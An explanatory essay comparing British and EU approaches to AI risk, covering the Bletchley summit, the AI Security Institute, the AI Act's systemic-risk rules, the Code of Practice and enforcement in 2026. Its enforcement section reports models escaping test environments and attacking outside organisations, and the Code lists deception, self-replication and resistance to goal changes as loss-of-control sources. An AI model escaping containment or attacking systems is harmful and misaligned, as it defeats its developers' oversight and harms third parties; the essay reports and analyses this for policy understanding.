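# Is the split between Britain and continental Europe over AI risk overstated?

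## The claimed split between Britain and continental Europe

Governments across Europe began writing policy on artificial intelligence (AI) in the late 2010s, and commentators often sort the results by geography. They say that Britain worries mainly about catastrophe from AI that helps somebody make a weapon or that people can no longer control, while continental Europe worries mainly about fundamental rights. These are legally protected rights, such as privacy, equality and an effective remedy, set out in the EU Charter and the European Convention on Human Rights. The claimed split concerns framing, that is, which harm a speaker or a law puts first, whom that harm threatens and what remedy follows.

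The claim is based on real events, but the comparison is uneven. The British events fall almost entirely within 2023, under one prime minister. The continental ones run from 2018 to 2024 and come mostly from the European Commission, the EU's executive.

### Britain's turn in 2023

Some of the best-known warnings about AI did come from Britain. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025), a history of British AI regulation, traces British concern about AI catastrophe to around 2012, when the London company DeepMind was starting to impress people. In 2014 the Cambridge physicist Stephen Hawking warned that full AI could end the human race, and the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a book about AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual task. Dangers on this scale are usually called existential risks, meaning risks of human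 extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects.

British politicians didn't take up the concern about superintelligent machines. A House of Commons committee worried in 2016 about bias in AI systems. A House of Lords committee considered superintelligent machines in 2018 and concluded that the real opportunities and risks were "of a far more mundane, yet still pressing, nature".

The government still held roughly that view in March 2023. *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023), a white paper (a formal statement of planned policy), asked existing regulators to apply five principles in their own fields: safety, transparency, fairness, accountability, and some way to contest a decision and get redress. Ministers chose not to put the principles into statute at first, and they wanted to regulate uses of AI rather than the underlying technology. They illustrated the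 risks with six invented cases. Deepfake pornography came first, under the heading of human rights, a biased credit-scoring tool came third, and cyberattacks came last. The order is not necessarily a ranking, but the list does not suggest a preoccupation with extinction. The white paper did include existential risk among the "high impact but low probability" risks that a new central unit would track. A Cambridge researcher found this encouraging, in a response published by the university's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER).

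The British government's emphasis then changed within about three months. In May the heads of Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI, along with hundreds of researchers, signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Ritchie and colleagues report that the three company heads also met Prime Minister Rishi Sunak that month and argued that Britain could lead an international summit. Sunak announced one in June. His government had earlier set up a £100 million taskforce to give the country its own AI capabilities and spread their use. It now redirected the taskforce to safety and appointed as its head Ian Hogarth, a technology entrepreneur who had publicly cautioned against a race to build ever more general AI. Given what ministers were still writing at the end of March, the shift seems to have come in late spring, though *From Principles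 to Rules* (2024), a paper on regulating the most capable models, dates it to early 2023.

The speech that people remember is *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (Sunak, 2023), given on 26 October at the Royal Society in London. Sunak quoted the extinction statement and raised the possibility that humanity could lose control of AI completely. But he first listed chemical and biological weapons, terrorism, cyberattacks, disinformation, fraud and child sexual abuse. He described loss of control, a situation in which people can no longer reliably direct, correct or shut down an AI system, as the most unlikely case as well as the most extreme, and told his audience that nobody needed to lose sleep over it at present. He declined to legislate because, he said, it is hard to write sensible laws for something one does not yet fully understand.

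A week later, ministers, companies and researchers met at Bletchley Park for the first global AI Safety Summit. The UK government's introduction for participants, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), limited the agenda largely to frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Within that, it covered two dangers, misuse (such as a model helping someone carry out a biological attack or a cyberattack) and loss of control. Severe harms of this kind are known as frontier risk. About 150 people attended, including a Chinese delegation. Participating countries and companies agreed to a plan for states to test the next generation of models before release, and the countries backed a scientific report on frontier AI led by the Canadian researcher Yoshua Bengio.

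The summit also gave Britain the institution that the claim of a split relies on most. The government turned its taskforce into the AI Safety Institute (AISI, renamed the AI Security Institute in 2025), the first state body of its kind in the world. Its job was to examine new models and prevent sudden advances from taking the country, and humanity, by surprise. Ritchie and colleagues put its funding at £100 million, far more than the EU or the United States gave their equivalents. AISI also hired well. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that two years earlier he would have expected a government testing body to go badly wrong, but that this one moved as fast as a start-up.

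### Brussels and fundamental rights

On the continental side, the European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence for Europe* (2018), the EU's first AI strategy, aims to raise investment and adoption, prepare workers and schools for change, and secure an ethical and legal framework in line with the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights. It lists safety and liability, criminal use, bias and discrimination as concerns. The remedies the Commission envisaged were often ones that an individual could use. The EU's new data-protection law, the General Data Protection Regulation, which was about to take effect, gave people a right, with exceptions, to refuse decisions made entirely by machine, and a right to meaningful information about the logic behind them.

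The European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI, a panel of outside experts, then turned the strategy into guidance. Its *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (December 2018) open their main framework with a chapter on respecting fundamental rights. The final version, the Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI*, followed in April 2019, after more than 500 comments on the draft. Under these non-binding guidelines, trustworthy AI should be lawful, ethical and robust. They set out seven requirements for putting this into practice, the last of which is accountability for what a system does, and include an assessment list for developers and for organisations that deploy AI.

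The AI Act was. The Commission sketched the approach in a white paper of 2020 and proposed the law in April 2021. The European Parliament adopted it in March 2024, and it came into force on 1 August 2024. Its core is a ladder of uses, which Gikay (2024), in *Risks, innovation, and adaptability in the UK's incrementalism*, describes as follows:

- At the top are uses whose risk the EU considers unacceptable. The Act prohibits them. Social scoring, where an authority or a company rates people by their behaviour and then treats them worse for it, is one.
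- High-risk uses are lawful, but only under conditions. Software that sorts job applications belongs here.
- Limited-risk uses carry little more than a duty of openness. A chatbot's provider, for example, has to make sure that users know they are dealing with a machine.
- A use that fits none of these carries no such duties.

A system's place on the ladder depends mainly on what somebody uses it for, and on whom. A model with no particular purpose has no obvious rung, which is one reason the legislators later added separate rules for general-purpose models, with a further tier for those that pose systemic risk.

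### The claim at its strongest

The strongest case for the split is that Britain and the EU responded differently to the same technology in the same two years, despite their shared legal past (Britain was an EU member until 2020). Britain built a laboratory to test models for weapons knowledge and loss of control, and passed no AI law. The EU passed a law about what AI does to job applicants, borrowers and suspects. The British approach is concerned with dangers to everybody at once, and its remedy is for the state to learn about them early. On the continent, the concern is harm to a particular person, which the law addresses by placing a duty on companies and giving people somewhere to complain. These differences appear in budgets and statutes as well as in speeches, so they can't be dismissed as rhetoric.

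The claim also carries a moral judgement. *The Illusory Normativity of Rights-Based AI Regulation* (2025) describes, but rejects, the received view that a commitment to fundamental rights drives the EU's approach. On that view, it points out, a country that regulates differently must care less about rights. Similarly, describing Britain as the country that takes catastrophe seriously suggests that its neighbours don't.

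Specialists who compare the two systems often draw a different contrast, which is a reason to doubt the claimed split. Gikay contrasts a single EU law across all industries with a British patchwork in which each regulator handles its own sector. Szczepański (2024), in *The United Kingdom and artificial intelligence*, a briefing for members of the European Parliament, calls the British approach "light-touch" and describes a government that would wait while the EU legislated. Ritchie and colleagues go further and place Britain between an American focus on growth and an EU focus on *safety*, which is nearly the reverse of the claimed split. All three describe a difference over how much to regulate and through whom. That difference between London and Brussels is real and probably the best documented one, but it isn't a difference over which harm matters most, since two governments can fear the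 same harm and still disagree about whether to pass a law.

In its white paper of March 2023, the British government expressed concern about discrimination, privacy and human dignity, and wanted to regulate uses of AI. The European Commission shared these concerns and also wanted to regulate uses of AI. At that date, their disagreement was almost entirely about whether to legislate.

### Qualifications from 2023 itself

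The UK government's own introduction to the Bletchley summit complicates the claim of a split. The government wrote that the summit's narrow agenda was "not to minimise" misinformation, bias, discrimination and job losses, which officials thought were better addressed elsewhere. They pointed to the white paper at home and to international bodies such as the OECD, a club of mostly rich economies, and the Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation that includes Britain and nearly all of the continent.

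How much is the disclaimer worth? It does show that Britain had a division of labour in mind, with the summit as one part of a larger policy. But "elsewhere", for domestic purposes, meant five principles without statutory force. A critic could fairly answer that the government had sent the rights problems to the weakest instrument it had. (Then again, it had sent frontier risk to an institute with no power to stop anything.)

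Ministers repeated the point in speeches. Sunak gave AISI a remit from bias and misinformation to the most extreme risks. Four days later Donelan, the technology secretary, discussed catastrophic risk alongside deepfakes and global inequality in *Secretary of State speech to AI fringe*. She also said the taskforce had recruited Rumman Chowdhury to lead its work on societal impacts.

The main evidence is the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which the participants signed. It first discusses AI in housing, employment, education, health and justice. It lists human rights, fairness, bias, privacy and data protection among the matters that need attention, and calls all of them critically important. It moves on to frontier AI and its potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" only after that. The listed participants include France,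 Germany, Ireland, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain and the European Union itself.

By signing the Declaration in November 2023, Britain, the EU and the EU's largest members all acknowledged both the "British" fear and the "continental" one. This is good evidence against the crudest form of the claim, that each side regards the other's worry as foolish, but poor evidence for anything stronger. The Declaration is not binding. Diplomats write such texts so that everyone can sign, and this one leaves each country free to classify risks according to its own circumstances and laws. Its earlier paragraphs cover human rights, but its joint agenda concerns only frontier risk, which is about what one would expect from a summit on frontier AI with a British host.

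The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) records that participants held a range of views about which risks should come first. Some suggested that wider societal harms might be an urgent threat to democracy, human rights and equality. Participants also noted that work on frontier risks does not exclude work on existing harms. At the summit, Britain and other countries welcomed the Council of Europe's negotiations on a treaty about AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

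The loudest objections to the summit's framing came from Britain and the United States, not the continent. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research body, argued that defining AI safety mainly by extreme risks would exclude every existing system from international efforts, despite overwhelming evidence that such systems can do harm and in many cases already do. In Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Safety Summit Faces Criticisms for Narrow Focus*, Jack Stilgoe of University College London suggested electoral misinformation, deepfake abuse, labour rights and privacy as other priorities. *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that the American vice-president, Kamala Harris, speaking at the US embassy in London, asked whether an algorithm's error that throws an old man off his health plan isn't existential for him. Most of the civil-society groups in town met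 at the British Library because they had not been invited to Bletchley.

Britain had also joined European and international efforts on AI. In April 2018, while still a member state, it was one of 24 EU countries that signed the declaration of cooperation on which the European Commission built its strategy. Two years later it helped to found the Global Partnership on AI, an international initiative. Opinio Juris' *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025) describes the partnership's purpose as supporting AI that is centred on people and consistent with human rights.

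### Three meanings of "overstated"

To call the split overstated could mean three quite different things, and evidence for one of them is often useless for another.

The claim that the split is overstated could mean that Britain and continental Europe do not differ at all. Both would then prioritise the same harms, to about the same degree, and back those priorities with comparable measures. This version is the easiest to refute, because a single lasting difference, such as in what each side funds, would disprove it.

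The claimed split could mean only a difference of emphasis. Both sides recognise both kinds of harm and do something about each, but Britain gives more of its attention to catastrophe and the continent more to rights. The Bletchley Declaration fits this reading well. But "emphasis" can describe almost any difference. If one side spends a hundred times as much as the other on a problem, the two differ in emphasis in some sense, but hardly in emphasis alone. This reading therefore needs some account of how large the difference is, and of whether the lesser concern ever gets funding or legislation.

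The difference could also be real but lie between kinds of institution rather than between countries. A body that tests frontier models will talk about frontier risk, and an equality regulator about discrimination, whether they are in London or Paris. On this reading, each country divides the work among its own institutions, and the split looks national only because people compare Britain's testing institute with Brussels's lawmakers. We would then expect disputes within a country, such as the quarrel between the Ada Lovelace Institute and the organisers of Bletchley, all of them British. Evidence against this reading would be two institutions with the same job, one on each side of the Channel, that still put different harms first.

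The last two readings can both be true. If every country has both kinds of institution, but only Britain's frontier testers have influence with their head of government, a disagreement between institutions would become a difference in national emphasis. A fair test must also allow for the possibility that the claim is not overstated at all.

### Tests for each case

Quotations can't settle how far Britain and continental Europe differ over AI risk, as coverage of Sunak's October speech shows. The Independent's *Human extinction risk from AI on same scale as pandemics* (2023) presented the speech as a warning of extinction. Computer Weekly's *Sunak sets scene for upcoming AI Safety Summit* opened with his view that the risks were serious but nothing to lose sleep over. City AM's *Rishi Sunak* led with his reluctance to rush into regulation. All three reports are accurate, but a reader of only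 one would think Britain was alarmed, calm or anxious to protect business, depending on the report.

Older quotations are no better as evidence. In 2019 Boris Johnson, then prime minister, asked at the UN General Assembly whether AI would bring "pink-eyed terminators sent back from the future". No policy on extreme risk immediately followed, and Ritchie and colleagues find that the national strategy of 2021 was still mostly about matters like bias, opacity and jobs, with a section near the end on work to address catastrophic dangers. Selective quotation can also mislead about the EU. The first aim of its 2018 strategy, which included a target of at least €20 billion of public and private investment by the end of 2020, could be quoted alone to suggest that the EU cares chiefly about money, but the strategy goes on to mention the Charter.

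Five questions are more useful than a quotation for judging a position on AI risk: who is speaking, which harm they put first, what binding measure followed, what money or staff followed, and whether the position lasted.

*Who speaks* matters because speakers differ in authority. As prime minister, Sunak could commit a government, while a Lords committee can only make recommendations and a campaign group can't officially do even that. An institution's name on a document can also be misleading. Szczepański's briefing carries the European Parliament's name but includes a notice that its content is the author's responsibility and not an official position of the Parliament.

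Which harm a speaker puts first is the direct test of framing, but also the easiest to fudge, because the order on the page can differ from the order of priority, as it does in the Bletchley Declaration. It helps to ask whom the speaker imagines as the victim and which harm they would still raise if they had time for only one. By that measure, Britain did put frontier risk first internationally in the autumn of 2023, with weapons and cyberattacks well ahead of extinction.

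Britain has a reputation for fearing catastrophe from AI, but unlike the EU it has no statute that imposes binding rules on the most capable models. Sunak's government conceded in February 2024 that every jurisdiction would eventually want mandatory rules for these systems, but introduced none. Labour won the election that July on a promise of binding regulation for the handful of companies that build the most powerful models. Rough (2026) found in *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing, that the government still had not introduced such a law as of October 2026. It had taken new powers to make AI safety regulations under the Crime and Policing Act 2026, chiefly to address illegal AI-generated content, but had not yet used them.

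*Money and staff* support the claim. AISI's £100 million and the researchers it hired are better evidence of commitment than government statements about AI, and in 2023 no continental government had matched them. This funding and hiring is the strongest evidence for the British half of the claimed split.

*Whether the position lasts* shows whether it is a settled policy or a passing concern. Over six years, the European Commission carried its concern with fundamental rights from a strategy into guidelines and then into a law. Britain turned towards extinction risk in a few months, and Rishi Sunak, the prime minister who made that change, was out of office within nine months of his speech. By November 2025, the international law blog Opinio Juris had published an article on the "sharp turn" that British policy had since taken. However, AISI outlasted Sunak's government, and as of October 2026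 Rough still describes its primary role as testing new models before and after release.

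## The EU AI Act's rules for models with systemic risk

The EU, unlike Britain, has a statute that covers frontier models. Part of the AI Act applies only to the most capable general-purpose models. It covers dangers including biological weapons and loss of control, which should be British concerns if the claimed split is right. The European Commission's AI Office, which supervises these models, has had the power to enforce the rules since 2 August 2026.

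### Which models the rules cover

Article 3(65) of the Act defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models reach so many people or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale through the companies that build products on a model.

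The definition therefore covers fundamental rights as well as public security. But the first condition, that a risk be specific to the most advanced models, is narrow. A small model can also reject a job applicant because of her surname, so discrimination may not meet it. This became a dispute in 2025, when experts had to decide which risks every developer must assess.

A model can enter the systemic-risk tier in two ways, according to the European Commission's *Article 51*, the official text as of July 2026. It may have high-impact capabilities, which evaluators establish with benchmarks and other technical tools. Or the Commission may decide that it has equivalent capabilities or impact, on its own initiative or after an alert from the Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts.

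For such a decision, the Commission has to consider the criteria in Annex XIII. The first criteria, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13* reproduces, are the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), the quality or size of the training data, and the amount of computation used in training. Later criteria include the kinds of input and output a model handles (such as biological sequences), its autonomy, the tools it can use and the number of its users. Under the Annex, a model is also presumed to have a high market impact if it is available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU.

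Because benchmarks take time and are disputed, the law also presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single calculations, such as additions or multiplications) in total. The law firm Pinsent Masons points out that developers should know in advance that they will exceed this threshold, because nobody trains such a model without planning for it. They must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing. A company can contest the presumption, but it must show from the model's capabilities that the model poses no systemic risk, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025).

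### A worked example

Researchers estimate the computation in a training run with a simple formula:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one. The factor of six is the approximate number of operations per parameter needed to train on each token. The model first makes a prediction, which takes about two operations per parameter (one multiplication and one addition). Working backwards through the model to find how each parameter should change takes about four more.

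Meta's Llama 3.1 models of July 2024 make a convenient pair, because the company published their sizes and the approximate amount of training text.

- *Below the threshold.* The middle-sized model has 70 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15 trillion tokens. 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 6.3 × 10^24 operations, or 63% of the threshold.
- *Above the threshold.* The largest has 405 billion parameters and saw about 15.6 trillion tokens. 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 operations, nearly four times the threshold.

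These two models came from the same company in the same month, and only the larger one falls under the presumption. The smaller would have joined it if Meta had kept going to about 24 trillion tokens. (The formula is also a slight underestimate for legal purposes, since the Act's total includes later fine-tuning and the computation that goes into making synthetic training data.)

The threshold measures the computation used to train a model, which is only an indirect measure of its danger. As methods improve, developers get the same capability from fewer operations, so a model below the threshold in 2026 may well be more capable than one above it in 2023. This is presumably why the law has the second route through Annex XIII and requires the Commission to adjust the threshold when technology makes that necessary. The threshold was still 10^25 operations in July 2026.

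### The duties, and the harms behind them

Every provider of a general-purpose model (the company that develops it and puts it on the market) has to document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Article 55 adds four duties for models with systemic risk:

- The provider must evaluate the model by state-of-the-art methods. This includes adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model do harm.
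- It must assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level, whether they come from the model's development, its release or its use.
- It must keep track of serious incidents and report them to the AI Office "without undue delay", along with possible corrective measures.
- It must protect the model, and the physical infrastructure that holds it, against attack.

Article 55 names no particular harms, but *Recital 110* of the Act gives two lists of them. Recitals are numbered explanations at the front of an EU law, which are not binding on their own but help courts and officials interpret the articles. The first list is general and includes major accidents, disruption of critical sectors, effects on democratic processes, and the spread of illegal, false or discriminatory content. The second is more specific. It includes help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, offensive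 cyber capabilities, interference with critical infrastructure, and models that copy themselves or train other models. It also includes harmful bias and discrimination, disinformation, harm to privacy, and a chain reaction that could affect an entire city.

Much of the second list comes from earlier international texts. Its opening item concerns "potential intentional misuse or unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". The same words appear in the Bletchley Declaration, which Britain and its guests signed a few weeks before EU negotiators settled the Act. Most of the rest follows, nearly word for word, a code of conduct for advanced AI that the G7 countries issued in October 2023. Britain, France, Germany and Italy are all members of the G7, and the EU takes part. Officials often copy language that others have already agreed, and a recital commits legislators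 to little. Still, the EU's own description of frontier risk consists partly of sentences that Britain helped to write, which is some evidence against the claimed split.

### How the tier entered the law in 2023

The Commission's proposal of April 2021 contained no rules for models with systemic risk. The European Parliament and the Council, where member governments sit, were still working on the text when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

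In June 2023 the Parliament proposed binding duties for developers of all "foundation models", then a common term for large models that others adapt to many tasks. Developers would have had to reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law. The draft did not mention weapons or loss of control by name, so at this stage it fitted the continental stereotype quite well.

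By October the negotiators were moving towards a tiered system, with light duties for most models and heavier ones for the most powerful. One practical argument for regulating the models themselves was that a small company building a recruitment tool on somebody else's model can't look inside the model or repair it. If the law covered only uses, the whole duty would fall on that company, the firm least able to carry it out.

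On 10 November 2023, eight days after the Bletchley summit ended, a technical meeting broke down because France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for foundation models. Later that month the three governments circulated a joint paper arguing that the risk lies in the application of AI and not in the technology itself. They proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". Developers would publish model cards, short documents on what a model can do and how they tested it, and would face no penalties at first. France and Germany also had companies to protect. Mistral in Paris and Aleph Alpha in Heidelberg hoped to compete with the American laboratories, and both had argued against the rules.

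Within a month of signing a declaration about catastrophic harm from frontier models, the EU's three largest economies took a position close to the British white paper of March 2023 on whether to impose binding rules on the companies that make them.

The Parliament's negotiators refused to drop the binding tier, and the two sides reached a deal late on 8 December after about 36 hours of talks over three days. The deal kept the tier, with a threshold of 10^25 operations. At the time, this threshold probably covered OpenAI's GPT-4, perhaps Google's Gemini, and no European model. The three governments got something resembling their codes of conduct, since companies may rely on a code of practice to show compliance until official technical standards exist.

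These negotiations make it hard to treat continental Europe as a single side in a comparison with Britain. The EU has binding rules on frontier models partly because its Parliament held out against the governments of its three largest economies. Those governments' stated concern was innovation, not greater attention to rights. British ministers had also cited innovation as their reason for not legislating on AI.

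### The Code of Practice

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which came out of this compromise, appeared on 10 July 2025. Independent experts wrote it at the Commission's invitation, with comments from nearly 1,000 participants. Yoshua Bengio, who also led the scientific report that countries had backed at Bletchley, chaired the drafting group on technical risk mitigation.

The Code has three chapters, and only the one on safety and security is for models with systemic risk. A company that signs it must always assess four risks:

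- *Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.* A model might make such attacks or accidents easier to bring about, or worse when they happen.
- *Loss of control.* The drafters mention deception, self-replication, resistance to changes in a model's goals and the pursuit of power as possible sources.
- *Cyber offence.* A model might enable large and sophisticated attacks on computer systems, including critical infrastructure.
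- *Harmful manipulation.* Someone might use a model to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations, or of people who make important decisions.

Sunak's government had also chosen weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control for the Bletchley agenda. Manipulation is closer to the rest of EU policy because it threatens elections and personal autonomy.

The company first writes a framework for judging and handling risk, then applies it to each model. For cyber offence, for example, it would describe scenarios in which the model could cause serious harm, such as an unskilled criminal using it to attack a hospital network. It would test how well the model finds and exploits software weaknesses, and estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be. The company then decides whether the risk is acceptable. To do this, it must define levels of risk in advance, state which it will accept,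 and leave a safety margin for its own uncertainty. If the risk is too high, the company must add safeguards and assess the model again, or hold back, restrict or withdraw it.

The company sends the AI Office a report on all this around the time of release. Outside evaluators also have to test the model, with some exceptions. Monitoring continues after release, and the company restarts the cycle when new evidence emerges.

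The deadlines for a first report after a serious incident give a more mixed picture of what the drafters had in mind. A company has two days to report if its model contributed to a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. It has five days for a serious security breach, which includes a model copying its own parameters out of the company's systems, and ten for a death. The longest deadline, fifteen days, applies to serious harm to health and to breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights.

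Signing the Code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must still show the AI Office in some other way that it meets its duties under Article 55. The Commission's first list of signatories, published in August 2025, had about two dozen names, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon. Mistral and Aleph Alpha, the two start-ups that had fought binding rules in 2023, also signed. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, saying that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. No Chinese company was on the list.

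### Discrimination moves down the list

The four mandatory risks differ from those first proposed. In the first draft, of November 2024, large-scale discrimination was in the main list alongside weapons, cyber offence and loss of control. The second draft, a month later, kept it but narrowed it to illegal discrimination. In the third draft, of March 2025, the drafters moved it, along with risks to privacy and other fundamental rights, to a second list of risks that companies might consider.

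The legal argument for the change was decent. Article 3(65) limits systemic risk to risks specific to high-impact capabilities, and the word "specific" would be redundant if every harm that a frontier model can cause counted. Discrimination by machine is much older than frontier models. Data-protection law, equality law and other parts of the Act already deal with software that sorts job applicants or borrowers.

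Critics had a decent argument too. The same definition names fundamental rights, and the legislators had put bias and discrimination into Recital 110. Bias in a model that underlies thousands of products can harm people through all of them at once, which is the kind of spread the definition's last condition describes. Several politicians who had negotiated the Act, including Brando Benifei, who led for the Parliament, wrote to the Commission to object that experts were using a voluntary code to narrow a law that elected legislators had agreed. Reporters Without Borders, a press-freedom group, left the drafting process.

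The final text went some way to meet them. Signatories have to follow a set procedure to look for further systemic risks, which includes considering risks to fundamental rights such as non-discrimination, privacy and freedom of expression. But while a company has to run the full assessment for biological weapons whatever it expects to find, it can stop considering discrimination once it concludes that the model poses no *systemic* risk of that kind.

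When British ministers renamed AISI in February 2025, they announced that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. About a month later, the EU's drafters made a similar change by taking discrimination off their main list of risks.

This is probably the strongest evidence in the Act's history against the claimed split. The drafters had a broad statutory definition that included rights, but when they had to choose the few harms that no frontier developer may skip, they chose weapons, hacking, loss of control and manipulation. The evidence is limited, though, because outside experts made the choice rather than a government, and many of them came from the international research community that AISI also draws on. That gives some support to the idea that the difference is between kinds of institution rather than between countries. Benifei and the other protesters could also point to a statute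 that named fundamental rights as part of systemic risk. British law had no real equivalent, and ministers could change the institute's focus by announcement.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties in Article 55 have applied since August 2025, but for the first year nobody could enforce them. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, a German trade report, sets out the powers that began on 2 August 2026:

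| Article | Power |
|---|---|
| 91 | Demand documents and information |
| 92 | Evaluate a model and require access to it |
| 93 | Order a company to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model |
| 101 | Fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The Commission can fine a company just for giving a misleading answer to a request for information. Before issuing an order, it normally holds a structured dialogue with the company, which can offer commitments that the Commission then makes binding.

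In the weeks before these powers took effect, two laboratories disclosed attacks by their own models. OpenAI said in July that its models had broken out of a test environment and breached Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic then said that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations.

The AI Office began with its mildest power, the request for information. It sent the first formal requests on 24 August and asked providers of systemic-risk models additional questions about Article 55, according to Mätzler, a lawyer who represents such providers, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. More than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received requests, Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. The questions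 covered safety and security, copyright, and transparency.

In September researchers revealed that OpenAI's agents had also attacked RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages, in May. The Commission admitted that OpenAI had not filed the incident report that the Act requires (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*). On the day the attack became public, a Commission spokesman said it was high time for these providers to get their house in order, and mentioned that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases. According to Cornelißen, ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, was by then testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Britain set up AISI to do this kind of work.

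The Scientific Panel held a special meeting on 9 October on subjects far from the stereotype of Brussels. The European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* page lists them as loss-of-control incidents, the ability to monitor models, and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems.

A few days later Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of technology, confirmed that OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese firms were among the companies under a binding request. Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026) quotes her as saying that the present risks are mainly in cybersecurity and warning of biological weapons later. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) summarises a Euronews report that OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over documents voluntarily, but that the AI Office found the documents insufficient.

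In November the Commission also asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since, and it asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or in January. The Commission replied that it had only sent requests for information and was assessing the answers (Stanciuc 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). After four months, enforcement had produced many questions and some public threats, but no announced fine, restriction or recall.

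It is also uncertain whether the rules cover these incidents. The definition of a general-purpose model excludes models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market" (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 51*), and the incidents happened during tests. The Commission says the duties apply from the start of a model's large pre-training run until its retirement. Recital 110 gives that reading some support, because it describes systemic risk as arising throughout a model's lifecycle. But the Act is mainly a law about products. Gianmarco Gori of the Vrije Universiteit Brussel told Soares that there is no clear consensus on the AI Office's powers over models still in testing. If the lawyers who doubt those powers are right, the EU's law on loss of control has a fairly large gap, because it would not apply to a model that escapes before its release.

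The AI Office is small, too. Agence Europe reported in June 2026 that 40 of the office's 140 staff worked on AI safety (*40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*), and Stan put the unit that evaluates models at 36 people (*EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, 2026). In a November letter that Uuk describes, three campaign groups warned that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves, and asked the EU to build the capacity to check.

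### The comparison with Britain

AISI can test a frontier model before release if the company agrees, but no statute on frontier AI lets it require a test or lets a British regulator recall a model because it might help someone build a weapon. The EU's AI Office can demand access, and companies that refuse risk a fine.

The duties in Article 55 also affect work done in Britain, because they bind any provider that places a model on the EU market, wherever it is based. Google must meet them for its Gemini models, which its DeepMind laboratory in London helps to develop. The EU's rules are the only binding ones made specifically for frontier risk that cover this British work.

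Britain and the EU have focused their efforts here on largely the same dangers, though the EU has the legal powers and Britain has the longer experience. Judging them only by statute would suggest that the EU is the one that takes catastrophe seriously, which is as misleading as the original claim. A right to inspect a model is of little use without people who know what to look for. Britain funded its institute better than the EU funded its own, and had been testing frontier models for well over two years before the AI Office could compel anyone to hand one over.

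The EU's AI Office and Britain's AISI have similar jobs and even draw on the same people. The European Commission announced in *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) that the AI Office's lead scientific adviser is Alessandro Abate of the University of Oxford. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who chairs the Scientific Panel, helped to build up CSER in Cambridge, and the panel's members include Markus Anderljung, who co-wrote Ritchie and colleagues' history of British AI regulation. The Code and the first enforcement questions suggest that the two institutions mostly put the same harms first, which we would not expect if nationality determined their priorities.

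The one remaining difference is that the Act's definition of systemic risk includes threats to fundamental rights, whereas Britain's AISI is not bound by such a definition. The Commission therefore included these threats when it announced enforcement, listing them as a fifth danger from advanced models after weapons, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation.

### A late addition for a few companies

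One objection is that the systemic-risk rules are a small part of the Act, and that the rest of it better shows what the EU cares about. The rules for general-purpose models take up one of thirteen chapters and six of 113 articles, and only some of those six are about systemic risk. The chapter on high-risk systems, such as software for recruitment or credit scoring, is many times longer. Legislators added the systemic-risk tier more than two years after the original proposal, and the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) acknowledged that only a handful of companies were developing models in that tier.

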